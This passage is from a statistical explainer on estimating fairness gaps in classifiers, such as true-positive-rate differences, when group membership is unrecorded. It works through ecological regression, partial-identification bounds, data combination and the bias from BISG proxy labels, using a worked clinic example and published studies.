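| Both | 129/200 = 0.645 | 601/800 = 0.751 | 0.2 | 0.73 |

The true gap across the network is −0.11, which is smaller than the gap within each neighbourhood because minority patients more often live near the good hospital. The regression line rises by 0.12 as s rises by 0.4, so it gives a gap of +0.30, with a TPR of 0.97 for the minority and 0.67 for the majority. An auditor would conclude that the model favours minority patients, when it serves them worse. The bounds wouldn't help the auditor catch the mistake, because +0.30 lies within their range of −0.41 to +0.34.

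Votes for George Wallace, a segregationist who ran for US president in 1968, show the same reversal. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations, so a naive regression suggests that Black voters favoured him. In South Carolina, the regression line slopes the other way. Kuriwaki and McCartan cite a survey in which 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for Wallace. The North Carolina pattern came from white voters, who supported him more in areas where more Black people lived.

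### Bounding the gap by the direction of the bias

Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, derive the size of this bias:

regression estimate − true gap = δ_W ÷ (variance of the area share).

The within-group association, δ_W, measures whether members of the same group have higher or lower rates in areas with a larger minority share. In the reversed example, both groups do better in Riverside, which makes δ_W 0.0122. The variance of s across patients with diabetes is 0.03, so the bias is 0.0122/0.03 ≈ 0.41, enough to turn −0.11 into +0.30.

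They compare the regression with a rival, the neighbourhood model, which Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1991) set out in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*. Freedman, Klein and colleagues were consultants to the law firm defending Los Angeles County in a voting-rights case. Their model assumes that people in the same area have the same rate whatever their group, so any gap between groups comes from where they live. In the original clinic example, it gives minority patients a TPR of 0.73 and majority patients 0.77, a gap of −0.04. Its bias depends on the between-group association, δ_B, which measures whether minority and majority members of the same area have different rates. Unless the true gap is zero, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

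When δ_W and δ_B have the same sign, which Elzayn and colleagues call contextual reinforcement, the true gap lies between the neighbourhood estimate and the regression estimate. This happens, for example, if the model does worse for minority patients than for their neighbours and also does worse for everyone in heavily minority areas. In the original clinic example, the gap is between −0.20 and −0.04. These bounds are useful because an analyst doesn't need to know the size of either effect or the direction they share.

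Elzayn and colleagues tried this on COVID-19 vaccination by political party, using vaccination rates and Republican vote shares for 3,115 US counties. The method of bounds put the gap, Republicans minus everyone else, between −77.4 and +52.8 percentage points. The regression gave −47.9 and the neighbourhood model −5.5. Under contextual reinforcement, the gap must be between those two figures, a range 67% narrower than the one from the method of bounds. To check the assumption, they linked health records to voter registration for about 1.3 million people and found both associations negative. Despite the large sample, this check is limited because at most about a third of any group in the linked records appears as vaccinated, far below the county figures. Many vaccinations must be missing from the records, possibly unevenly.

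In an equalized-odds audit, contextual reinforcement is plausible where minority neighbourhoods have the poorer clinics. It fails where minority patients live near the better hospitals, as in the reversed example. An auditor who assumed it there would report a gap between +0.06 and +0.30, which has the wrong sign. Using the correct signs for the two associations would give a range of −0.41 to +0.06, which contains the true gap but does not show which group is worse off.

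Other attempts to narrow the bounds have had mixed results. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, let group rates vary linearly with the make-up of the area and tested the resulting bounds on 459 datasets with known true values. On the datasets that met their criteria for using the method, the bounds were about 45% narrower than Duncan and Davis's and contained the true value more than 97% of the time. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) reports very wide bounds on gaps in pass rates, which monotonicity restrictions narrowed only slightly.

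### When can the regression be trusted?

Kuriwaki and McCartan set out a condition under which the regression gives the right answer on average. Among areas that are alike on a set of measured characteristics, each group's rate must be unrelated to the area's demographic make-up and population. This resembles the condition for drawing causal conclusions from observational data, and the remedy is similarly to measure the confounders and control for them. If the clinic had several neighbourhoods at each level of record quality, with varied minority shares, comparing only neighbourhoods with the same record quality would recover the gap of −0.20.

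The regression has to include the product of every characteristic and every group share, so that each group's rate can vary separately with the characteristics. The analyst then predicts the outcome for each area as if everyone in it belonged to one group, and averages the predictions, weighting each area by how many members of that group live there. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, developed a more flexible version that does not require the analyst to know the shape of these relationships.

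Adding controls can reduce the variation available for estimation. In the Wallace example, the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860 would be an excellent control, but it predicts the present Black share so closely that little variation would be left. An auditor who controls for neighbourhood income, hospital and housing may have the same problem.

Kuriwaki and McCartan tested the methods on North Carolina's voter file, which records the race and party of 5.1 million people in 2,465 precincts. In the file, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's model estimated a gap of 72 points. Controlling for education, age, income, density and distance to a city or university reduced the error by only six points. This is partly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere,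 and those precincts have the most influence on the fitted line.

A second test, on ballots from 63 congressional districts, used the methods to estimate how many people voted for one party for president and another for the House. The methods mostly understated the true figure. An error of 18 points, as in the North Carolina test, might not matter much to a court that only needs to know whether voting is racially polarised, but it is nearly as large as the clinic's entire TPR gap.

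Data on areas alone cannot confirm that the condition holds. Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest asking how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be, relative to the measured ones, to overturn the result. An estimate outside the limits given by the method of bounds may also be a sign that the condition fails, although in a small sample an estimate can fall outside them by chance.

### Average outcomes and error rates

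Most of this evidence comes from voting, and all of it concerns average outcomes, such as the share of a group that is vaccinated or registered with a party. King, Elzayn and colleagues, and Kuriwaki and McCartan do not estimate a TPR or an FPR. The same algebra applies, since a TPR is an average outcome among people with the condition, but none of them tested how well the estimates work for a classifier. In a classifier audit, s is also unknown, and the regression's assumption must hold separately among people with and without the condition.

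The regression also has fewer people to work with, because only 1,000 of the clinic's patients have diabetes. Even if every assumption held, its estimate of the TPR gap would have a standard error of about 0.08, compared with 0.04 if the clinic had recorded everyone's group. Outcomes that cluster by place add further uncertainty. Maharela (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, found that an audit using a decision threshold from another population could raise false alarms up to 21% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. Calibrating the threshold on the audited population brought the rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%.

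For sex, the method is nearly useless. Nearly every neighbourhood is about half women, so the line has to extend from a narrow cluster of points to hypothetical areas with only men or only women. If the share of women had a standard deviation of two percentage points across the clinic's neighbourhoods, the standard error of the TPR gap would be about 0.7.

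## What can two datasets reveal together when neither holds both group and outcome?

The clinic's file and the census tables behind BISG have surname and address in common. From the file, an auditor can calculate how often the model misses diabetes among patients called Rivera in Riverside. From the census tables, the auditor can estimate the share of Riveras there who belong to the minority, for example 80%. Neither source shows whether the Riveras whom the model missed belong to the minority, and the two can't be linked person by person because the census tables contain only shares.

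Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show that the gaps in TPR and FPR are generally not identified when neither dataset holds both group and outcome. Even with unlimited records in both datasets, many different gaps would fit equally well. They call any single estimate "spurious" and instead compute the range of gaps that fit, so the gap is partially identified. They compute this range from the group probability for each combination of proxies, rather than from a group classifier's error rate as some other bounds do. The range is as narrow as the data allow, because for every value in it, some assignment of patients to groups reproduces both datasets.

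The calculation assumes the group probabilities are correct for the clinic's patients. The clinic can have a different mix of surnames and neighbourhoods from the census, but the minority share among people named Rivera in Riverside, for example, must be the same in both. Otherwise, the range may not contain the true gap.

### The limits within one cell

All patients with the same proxy values form a cell, and Duncan and Davis's reasoning about areas applies to each cell. Suppose a cell has 100 patients, 30 of them in the minority, and the model correctly flags 40 of the 100 as having diabetes. At most 30 of those 40 can belong to the minority, and possibly none do, because the 70 majority patients could account for all 40. The share of the cell that is both in the minority and correctly flagged therefore lies between 0% and 30%. If the cell had 80 minority patients, the 20 majority patients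 could account for at most 20 of the 40 correct flags, so the share would lie between 20% and 40%.

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet inequalities. If p is the minority share of a cell and q is the share that the model correctly flags, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(p, q).

More records would make p and q more precise but would not determine the overlap between group membership and correct flags. A table of group against correct flag has four entries, and the auditor knows only its row and column totals, which leaves one entry free to vary.

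If the correct flags were split between the two groups in proportion to their size, the overlap would be 30% × 40% = 12%. A proportional split always satisfies the inequalities, and if the missed cases are also split in proportion, both groups have the same TPR. A single cell can therefore never prove that a gap exists, and evidence of one has to come from differences between cells.

### From cells to a gap

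Suppose surnames and addresses sort the clinic's 10,000 patients into three cells, and for nine in ten patients these proxies predict the group with 98% certainty.

| Cell | Patients | Minority | Diabetes, flagged | Diabetes, missed | Minority among the flagged | Minority among the missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly minority | 1,500 | 1,470 | 90 | 60 | 60 to 90 | 30 to 60 |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 380 | 73 | 27 | 0 to 73 | 0 to 27 |
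| Mostly majority | 7,500 | 150 | 597 | 153 | 0 to 150 | 0 to 150 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2,000 | 760 | 240 | 60 to 313 | 30 to 237 |

The last two columns follow from the inequalities. In the mostly minority cell, only 30 patients belong to the majority, so at least 60 of the 90 correctly flagged patients must belong to the minority.

To find the lowest possible gap, the auditor gives the minority as few correct flags and as many misses as the limits allow. Its TPR is then 60 ÷ (60 + 237), or 0.20. The majority gets the remaining 700 correct flags and 3 misses, for a TPR of almost 1, and the gap is −0.79. The opposite arrangement gives the minority a TPR of 313 ÷ (313 + 30), or 0.91, and the majority 447 ÷ (447 + 210), or 0.68, for the highest possible gap, +0.23. Kallus and colleagues prove that, with two groups, these two arrangements always fit the data and give the ends of the range.

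The range includes the true gap of −0.20, but it also includes zero, even though the proxies nearly determine group membership for 9,000 patients. The range is this wide because of the 150 minority patients in the mostly majority cell. The two datasets are consistent with all 150 having diabetes, a large number given that only 200 minority patients actually have the disease.

The same problem affects any rare condition. The model correctly flags 7.6% of all the clinic's patients, so in a typical cell the upper limit is useful only if the minority share is below 7.6%, and the lower limit only if the share is above 92.4%. If the clinic had only addresses, with Hillside 10% minority and Riverside 50%, neither limit would help, and the TPR gap could be anything from −1 to +1. The earlier range for those neighbourhoods, −0.64 to +0.30, assumed that the auditor also knew the minority share among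 patients with diabetes.

Demographic parity is easier to check because the group sizes are known. The model flags 292, 179 and 1,279 patients in the three cells, counting those with and without diabetes, and the inequalities bound the gap in flag rates between −0.06 and +0.17. The auditor divides the minority's flags by 2,000, the number of minority patients implied by the census shares. The denominator of the minority's TPR, the number of minority patients with diabetes, is unknown and could be anywhere from 120 to 400. Moving a correctly flagged patient from the majority to the minority changes the numerator and denominator of both groups' TPRs, so Kallus and colleagues bound correct flags and misses separately, then combine the bounds as above.

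A disease registry could supply the missing denominator. If the auditor learned that exactly 200 minority patients have diabetes, the range for the TPR gap would shrink to between −0.58 and +0.11, about two-thirds of its former width. It would not shrink further because the proxies don't show which patients those are. The range for the FPR gap is narrower even without the registry, −0.02 to +0.19, because 9,000 of the 10,000 patients are healthy, so a few uncertain ones matter less.

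With three or more groups, the possible gaps form a region instead of an interval, because the gap between white and Black patients limits the gap between white and Asian patients. Kallus and colleagues compute the boundary of this region with a series of linear programs. Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification in Moment Models with Incomplete Data*, use optimal transport to extend the approach to a much wider class of quantities. In effect, their method pairs records from the two datasets that have the same proxies, choosing the pairing that makes the quantity largest or smallest.

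### When do the data fix the gap?

The range shrinks to a single value if, in every cell, either everyone belongs to the same group or everyone has the same outcome and the same prediction. Strong proxies for group, or for outcome and prediction together, narrow the range even when they are imperfect.

How strong the proxies need to be depends on the cells. Suppose the clinic learned the true group of all 9,000 patients in its two large cells, so that only the mixed cell remained uncertain. That would establish 97 of the minority's correct flags and 65 of its misses. The TPR gap would then lie between −0.30 and −0.05, and the auditor could conclude that the model detects diabetes less often in the minority. The auditor could not conclude this while group membership in the large cells was still 2% uncertain.

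The other option is to assume that group is independent of outcome and prediction given the proxies. Every cell then splits in proportion to the group shares at each proxy value, and the two datasets determine every gap. For the clinic, this split gives the minority about 128 correct flags and 72 misses, a TPR of 0.64 against the majority's 0.79. The estimated gap of −0.15 understates the size of the true gap by a quarter.

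The independence assumption fails here because the model misses more minority patients than majority patients within the same cell. It implies that patients with the same surname and address fare equally whatever their group, which rules out much of what an auditor is looking for. Kallus and colleagues consider it too unrealistic because a few proxies are unlikely to capture everything that connects group with outcome. An auditor can't disprove it from the two datasets either, since a proportional split always fits them.

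One possible compromise is a smoothness assumption, under which people with similar proxies and the same outcome have similar chances of belonging to each group. If two applicants earn $50,000 and $51,000 and both get a loan, they should be about equally likely to be Black. The two datasets can rule out versions of this assumption that are too strict, but they cannot confirm that a looser version is true.

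### Mortgages, blood thinners and voters

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on two datasets that record race, so that they could hide it and compare the ranges with the truth. For mortgages, they used public records collected under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act for white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants who earned up to $100,000 a year in 2011 and 2012. The lender's file was a random sample of 14,903 applications with race removed. The outside table was the full set, about a thousand times larger. The proxies were county, income or both.

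The public records do not show who later defaulted, so the study measures only demographic disparity, the difference in approval rates. The records also contain no surnames, which ruled out a test of BISG itself. Kallus and colleagues plot the ranges without listing the endpoints, and describe them as fairly wide. Each range contained the true disparity. When the researchers compared one group with everyone else, none of the ranges excluded zero at the 5% significance level. Sampling error was small compared with the width of the ranges, so a larger sample would hardly have narrowed them.

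County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely narrowed the range. None of the proxies predicted approval well. With income alone and the strongest smoothness assumption the data permitted, the range implied that white applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or roughly equal to it. The size of that difference remained unclear, and so did whether white applicants or Asian and Pacific Islander applicants had the higher approval rate.

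Their second study had much stronger proxies. It used data on 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients and is dangerous to get wrong. Doctors had already found each patient's best dose by trial over several weeks. Kallus and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict the dose and flagged patients whose predicted dose was above 35 milligrams a week. The TPR is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the algorithm recommends one. They split the patients at random into two halves, using one as the hospital's file and the other as the outside table. As proxies, they used variants of two genes that affect the dose, the patient's current medications, or both.

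| Comparison of TPRs | Genes only | Genes and medications |
|---|---|---|
| Asian patients and the rest | Lower for Asian patients | Lower for Asian patients |
| Black patients and the rest | Direction unclear | Higher for Black patients |
| White and Asian patients | Higher for white patients | Higher for white patients, by a clearer margin |
| White and Black patients | Direction unclear | Direction unclear |

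The ranges for Asian patients excluded zero when genes were the only proxy, so the algorithm is more likely to under-dose Asian patients who need a high dose. The range for Black patients against the rest excluded zero at the 95% confidence level only after Kallus and colleagues combined the two kinds of proxy. As in the mortgage study, the paper shows the widths of these ranges only in charts.

Genes are unusually good proxies because the same variants differ in frequency between racial groups and help determine the right dose. Few lenders or hospitals have a comparable proxy for the decisions they want to audit. The random split also made the two halves representative of the same patients, but a hospital that relies on a census table cannot assume that the table represents its patients.

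Surname and address, the proxies most auditors have, did far worse in a later test. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict who voted in the 2016 US election in six southern states where voters report their race. They computed race probabilities from names and census block groups, then applied Kallus and colleagues' ranges to 150,000 people per state. The probabilities were fairly good, with a randomly chosen Black voter receiving a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen other voter 85% to 90% of the time. The ranges always contained the true gap, but for flag rates, FPR and TPR they consistently spanned −0.5 to +0.5, too wide to show which group was worse off.

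A different method that also used the true race of 1,500 of the 150,000 people in each state gave ranges 3.8 times narrower on average. It used this small sample to check the direction of two associations, much as contextual reinforcement does for areas. Nearly all of the narrower ranges showed the direction of the gap. A labelled sample too small to measure the gap precisely by itself can therefore still add a great deal to what surnames and addresses reveal.

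### Constructing the missing table

Some auditors can run the classifier on any input. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, consider a bank whose model approves loans based on savings and occupation. The bank knows what share of its customers has each combination of savings and occupation, and a census table gives the share of people with each combination of occupation and ethnicity. The model doesn't use ethnicity, so it makes the same decision for everyone with the same savings and occupation. An auditor who can run the model is missing only the joint distribution of savings, occupation and ethnicity.

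In their first approach, Ramineni and colleagues use a grid to construct the joint distributions that fit both tables. Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, and the two tables leave two of the eight shares free. Ramineni and colleagues try 100 values for each free share, which gives up to 10,000 joint distributions. They compute the fairness measure for each and report the lowest, the highest and the average. If the mix of occupations differs between the bank's customers and the census, Ramineni and colleagues keep the census mix and take from the bank only how savings vary within each occupation.

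The grid is practical only for tiny problems. With five yes-or-no variables, it would need 10³⁶ combinations. It is also unnecessary for demographic disparity, which is linear in the free shares, so a linear program can find the highest and lowest values directly.

To test the ranges, Ramineni and colleagues generated 1,000 random populations, each with a random classifier, and paired each population with 25 versions of the two tables, 24 of them deliberately mismatched. All 25,000 ranges contained the true value. The ranges for demographic disparity had an average width of 0.57, out of a maximum of 2. The average of the values in each range had an average error of −0.002, and Ramineni and colleagues conclude that it is reasonably accurate in most cases.

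That conclusion seems too strong. The errors cancelled out across 1,000 random classifiers because these favoured either group about equally often, but individual errors were often large, with a standard deviation of 0.15. An auditor with one classifier can't rely on that cancellation. The average also depends on weighting every grid point equally, which neither table justifies.

Ramineni and colleagues then used three real datasets: Adult, COMPAS and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). They reduced each to three yes-or-no variables. In Adult, for example, the internal table had capital gains and marital status, and the outside table had marital status and sex. They measured disparate impact, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other group's. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission regards a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.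 Every value in the range for Adult was below 0.8, so the two tables alone were enough to indicate possible discrimination. Marital status is an unusually strong proxy for sex in Adult, because the dataset has far more husbands than wives.

The second approach adds an assumption to get a single estimate, and it has two versions. Marginal preservation keeps one table as it is and adds the remaining variable in the proportions found within each value of the shared variable. This makes the same independence assumption as before, with occupation as the only proxy. Latent naive Bayes assumes that people fall into a few hidden types and that all the variables are independent within each type. For disparate impact, marginal preservation was off by 0.047 for sex in Adult, 0.000 for race in COMPAS and 0.178 for sex in German Credit. Latent naive Bayes had larger errors in all three cases, at 0.162,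 0.001 and 0.190. An error of 0.178 is large enough to move a ratio of 0.95 below the 0.8 threshold.

Neither of these measures is an error rate, but an earlier paper under the same main title tests the TPR gap. Ramineni and colleagues split each dataset into two tables with one variable in common, sampled synthetic people from the joined table, and ran a decision tree on them. They tried three ways of joining the tables, including the two above, with two choices of shared variable for each dataset. They also tried a baseline that treats all the variables, including the group, as unrelated.

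| Data and groups | Error in the TPR gap, six joined datasets | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.005 to 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Adult, sex | 0.030 to 0.148 | 0.071 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.016 to 0.063 | 0.146 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.010 to 0.054 | 0.012 |
| German Credit, age | 0.048 to 0.085 | 0.062 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.045 to 0.071 | 0.056 |

Ramineni and colleagues conclude that their estimates closely match the real ones. The baseline treats group as unrelated to everything else, so it estimates a gap of about zero, and its error is roughly the size of the true gap. Joining the datasets was clearly more accurate than the baseline for race in COMPAS, where the true gap was about 0.15 and the estimates were off by at most 0.06. For sex in Adult, the hidden-types method was off by about twice the true gap. In German Credit, joining the tables was about as accurate as reporting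 no gap.

COMPAS also had a favourable shared variable, a risk score related to both race and reoffending. Because Ramineni and colleagues made both tables from the same people, the group shares within each value of the shared variable matched exactly. A bank that combined its own file with a national census would have to assume that its applicants in each occupation had the same ethnic make-up as everyone else in that occupation.

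## What happens to the gap when estimated group labels are treated as true?

A range such as −0.79 to +0.23 is little use to a clinic deciding whether to replace its model, so auditors often settle for a single number. They use a group classifier, such as BISG with a cut-off, to assign every patient to the minority or the majority, then compute each group's error rates as if the labels were correct. The resulting gap is usually wrong even with unlimited data, and the error depends on which patients are mislabeled.

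### Why wrong labels shrink the gap

Suppose the clinic's group classifier is right for 80% of the patients in each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to whether the diabetes model flags a patient. Of the 200 minority patients with diabetes, it labels 160 correctly and puts 40 in the majority. Of the 800 majority patients with diabetes, it puts 160 in the minority.

| Label | Truly minority | Truly majority | Detected by the model | Measured TPR |
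|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (320) | 160 | 160 | 96 + 128 = 224 | 0.70 |
| Majority (680) | 40 | 640 | 24 + 512 = 536 | 0.788 |

The measured gap is −0.088, less than half the size of the true gap of −0.20. Each labelled group is a mixture of the two true groups, so its TPR lies between theirs.

Call the share of a labelled group that really belongs to it the group's purity, counting only people with the condition. Patients with the wrong label have the same TPR as the rest of their true group, so

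- TPR of the labelled minority = purity × TPR(minority) + (1 − purity) × TPR(majority);
- TPR of the labelled majority = purity × TPR(majority) + (1 − purity) × TPR(minority).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = true gap × [P(minority | labelled minority) + P(majority | labelled majority) − 1].

For the clinic, the purities are 160/320 = 0.50 and 640/680 = 0.94, so the bracketed factor is 0.44. This factor equals 1 only if every label is right, and 0 if the labels are no better than guesses. The FPR gap shrinks by a similar factor, calculated from the purities among people without the condition. Both groups have the same base rate here, so that factor is also 0.44, and the FPR gap falls from +0.05 to +0.02.

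The measured gap shrinks more when the minority is smaller. The group classifier mislabels 20% of patients in each group, so it labels 160 of the 800 majority patients as minority, along with 160 of the 200 minority patients. Half of the labelled minority group is then majority patients. If the two groups had equal numbers of patients with diabetes, both purities would be 0.80 and the measured gap would be −0.12. If the minority made up only 5% of patients with diabetes, its labelled group would be 83% majority patients and the measured gap would be −0.03. The diabetes model would then look nearly fair, even though it still missed minority patients twice as often as majority patients.

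A better probability model does not remove the problem. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) derive the same kind of shrinkage for an "oracle" classifier, which uses the exact group probability for every name and address to assign each person to the more likely group. Within any one area, the measured disparity is smaller than the true one by a fraction equal to the sum of the two impurities, where a group's impurity is the share of people assigned to it who belong to the other group. The result assumes that, among people of the same race in the same area, the outcome is unrelated to the name.

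Labels can also distort the count of each group, because the errors from rounding each probability to a label need not cancel. When Chasalow and colleagues labeled every voter in Florida's voter file with their most likely race according to BISG, the labels overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points.

### When the mistakes depend on the prediction

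When the shrinkage formula holds, an auditor can trust the sign of the measured gap and treat its size as a minimum. But the formula requires mislabelled patients to have the same TPR as the rest of their true group, which is doubtful when the labels come partly from addresses. Minority patients whom BISG labels as majority tend to live in mostly majority neighbourhoods, where they may use different clinics.

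The table below shows three versions of the clinic. In all of them the true gap is −0.20 and the group classifier is right for 80% of each group. Only the distribution of detected cases differs.

| Where records are better | Minority, right label | Minority, wrong label | Majority, right label | Majority, wrong label | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 96 of 160 | 24 of 40 | 512 of 640 | 128 of 160 | −0.09 |
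| Majority areas | 84 of 160 | 36 of 40 | 552 of 640 | 88 of 160 | −0.33 |
| Minority areas | 104 of 160 | 16 of 40 | 488 of 640 | 152 of 160 | +0.06 |

In the second version, the model detects diabetes well in mostly majority areas and poorly elsewhere. The estimated labels put well-served minority patients in the majority group and badly served majority patients in the minority group, which exaggerates the gap. In the third version, the good hospital is in a mostly minority area, and the measured gap has the wrong sign. The group classifier is equally accurate in all three versions, so a published accuracy figure would not help the auditor tell them apart.

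Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out where this bias comes from. BISG had supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics had found that it seemed to exaggerate disparities, but nobody had explained why. Chen and colleagues analysed thresholded labels, which assign a person to a group only if the probability exceeds a cut-off and drop everyone else. Their formula for the bias in a group's measured rate simplifies to two terms:

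measured rate − true rate = W × (rate among people wrongly included − rate among people rightly included) − L × (rate among members left out − rate among people rightly included),

where W is the share of the labelled group that doesn't belong to it, and L is the share of the true group that the label leaves out.

They wrote it for approval rates, but it also applies to a TPR if the calculation includes only people with the condition. In the second version of the clinic, the TPR is 0.55 among majority patients wrongly included in the minority, 0.525 among minority patients with the right label and 0.90 among minority patients left out. The bias is 0.5 × 0.025 − 0.2 × 0.375 = −0.06, so the minority's measured TPR is 0.54 instead of 0.60. Almost all of the bias comes from the patients left out.

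Each term can be positive or negative, so the estimated gap can be too large or too small. Chen and colleagues give an example of each term exaggerating a gap. Both examples use a rich neighbourhood where 70% of applicants belong to the advantaged group, and an equally large poor one where 30% do. In the first, a lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, but an auditor who labels applicants by neighbourhood measures 100% and 0%. In the second, the lender approves disadvantaged applicants 10 points more often than advantaged applicants in the same neighbourhood. The disadvantaged group's overall approval rate is still 10 points lower, because more of its members live in the poor neighbourhood, where approval rates are lower. The auditor measures a gap of 46 points.

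Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded race. They estimated each applicant's race from the racial make-up of their census tract and compared the estimates with the recorded race. The estimated labels understated approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants and got the white rate about right, so they overstated the disparity. The main reason was that the labels identify Black and Hispanic applicants who live in tracts dominated by their own group, and these applicants had lower approval rates than other Black and Hispanic applicants.

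The overstatement grew with the cut-off. At 0.5, only 6.5% of applicants had no label, compared with 63% at 0.9. Chen and colleagues advise against concluding that a low cut-off is better. At 0.5, one bias happened to offset more of the other, and the balance could differ in another dataset.

### Estimated race in regression audits

Regulators and insurers often measure disparities with a regression that includes race and some legitimate pricing factors. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, prove that a regression on estimated labels mixes the true group effects, just as estimated labels mix the TPRs above. They tested how much this matters on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and address, and assigned each voter the average car-insurance quote for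 a standard driver of the same age and sex in that ZIP code.

The estimated labels put about a third of Black voters in the white group. To isolate the effect of this mixing, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race and regressed it on the estimated labels. They then repeated the regression with the real premiums. The table shows each group's monthly premium relative to white voters, in dollars.

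| | Reported race | Mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +2.66 | +1.71 | +3.42 |
| Hispanic | +3.55 | +2.52 | +3.32 |
| Asian | +2.04 | +1.68 | +1.77 |

Mixing alone cut the Black–white difference by 36%, close to the 40% that the two-group shrinkage formula gives for these labels. With real premiums, the estimated labels overstated the difference by 29%. They understated the Hispanic and Asian differences in the same data, so an auditor could not apply one rule of thumb to all groups.

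Place is again part of the explanation, because the labels assign too many residents to a group in ZIP codes where its share is unusually large, and these ZIP codes also have unusual premiums. Adding age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment to the regression reduced the Black–white difference to 1.74 with reported race and 2.27 with estimated race, so the overstatement remained about 30%. Place probably matters more here than in a typical audit, because the premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex.

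### Should the group classifier be as accurate as possible?

In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) found that a group classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it measured the gap. They trained seven classifiers to guess people's sex from the other columns of the Adult data and used each to measure the TPR gap of a model that predicts income. The true gap was 0.115. The most accurate classifier, right for 84.5% of people, gave 0.124, while the least accurate, at 82.7%, gave 0.120. Another, at 83.8%, gave 0.205. Six of the seven overstated the gap. If label mistakes were unrelated to the income model's predictions, only sampling error could cause this.

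Awasthi and colleagues also construct a case in which the true gap is 0 but the gap estimated with the most accurate possible group classifier is 1. In this case, the feature that best predicts group is also the one the audited model uses to make its prediction, so the classifier assigns everyone the model flags to one group and everyone else to the other.

Even when label mistakes are unrelated to predictions, the amount the gap shrinks depends on how the mistakes divide between the groups, as well as on how many there are. Suppose each group has 500 people with the condition and the group classifier mislabels 200 of these 1,000 people. If it mislabels 100 from each group, both labelled groups have a purity of 0.80 and the gap shrinks to 60% of its true size. If it mislabels 200 from one group, that labelled group has 300 people and a purity of 1. The other has 700 people, 500 of whom belong,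 for a purity of 0.71, and the gap shrinks only to 71%. The gap shrinks less in the second case because the mislabelled people make up 29% of one labelled group, which reduces the gap less than making up 20% of both.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of mistakes and equally large groups, the best group classifier for estimating the gap divides its mistakes between the groups as unevenly as possible. Their calculations show the same pattern for groups of unequal size, although it then matters which group has the mistakes. With 100 mistakes among the clinic's 1,000 patients with diabetes, error rates of 10% in both groups would shrink the gap to −0.133. A group classifier that labels only 100 of the 200 minority patients as minority, and no majority patients as minority, would give −0.178. If all 100 mistakes were on majority patients, the gap would again be −0.133.

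Labelling people as minority only when the evidence is strong can make the overstatement worse, as a stricter cut-off did in Chen and colleagues' mortgage data. The patients with the strongest evidence have distinctive surnames and live in heavily minority areas, so they may not be typical of their group.

### Undoing the mistakes

An auditor who knows how often the group classifier errs can work backwards from the labelled groups to the real ones. A confusion matrix for the group classifier records how often people in each true group receive each label. For the clinic it is 80% right and 20% wrong in both groups, so the labelled totals must satisfy

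- 0.8 × minority + 0.2 × majority = 320
- 0.2 × minority + 0.8 × majority = 680

Solving the equations gives 200 minority and 800 majority patients with diabetes. Replacing the right-hand sides with the labelled counts of detected patients, 224 and 536, gives 120 minority and 640 majority patients detected. The TPRs are then 120 ÷ 200 = 0.60 and 640 ÷ 800 = 0.80, the true values. Solving the equations is the same as multiplying the labelled counts by the inverse of the confusion matrix. Dividing the measured gap by the shrinkage factor also gives the true gap, since −0.088 ÷ 0.44 = −0.20.

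The method needs a group classifier that does better than chance. If the two error rates added up to 100%, the two equations would carry the same information and have no unique solution. The error rates must also be correct for people with the condition, who may be older or live in different places than the people the classifier was tested on. Small mistakes in these rates can change the corrected gap a lot. If the clinic believed its group classifier was right 85% of the time instead of 80%, the corrected gap would be −0.15, and if it believed 75%, the gap would be −0.32.

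The simple correction also requires the labels' error rates to be the same for patients the model detects and patients it misses. In the clinic with better records in majority areas, the labels already exaggerate the gap at −0.33, and the correction would make it −0.74. Using separate error rates for detected and missed patients would fix this, but the auditor would have to estimate twice as many rates.

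Correcting the gap also adds variance. The clinic's measured gap of −0.088 has a standard error of about 0.03. Dividing by 0.44 raises the standard error to about 0.07, even if the group labels' error rates are known exactly, compared with 0.04 if the clinic had recorded everyone's group. If the error rates were estimated from a random sample of 500 patients, only about ten would be minority patients with diabetes, and an estimated accuracy of 80% for them would have a standard error of about 13 points.

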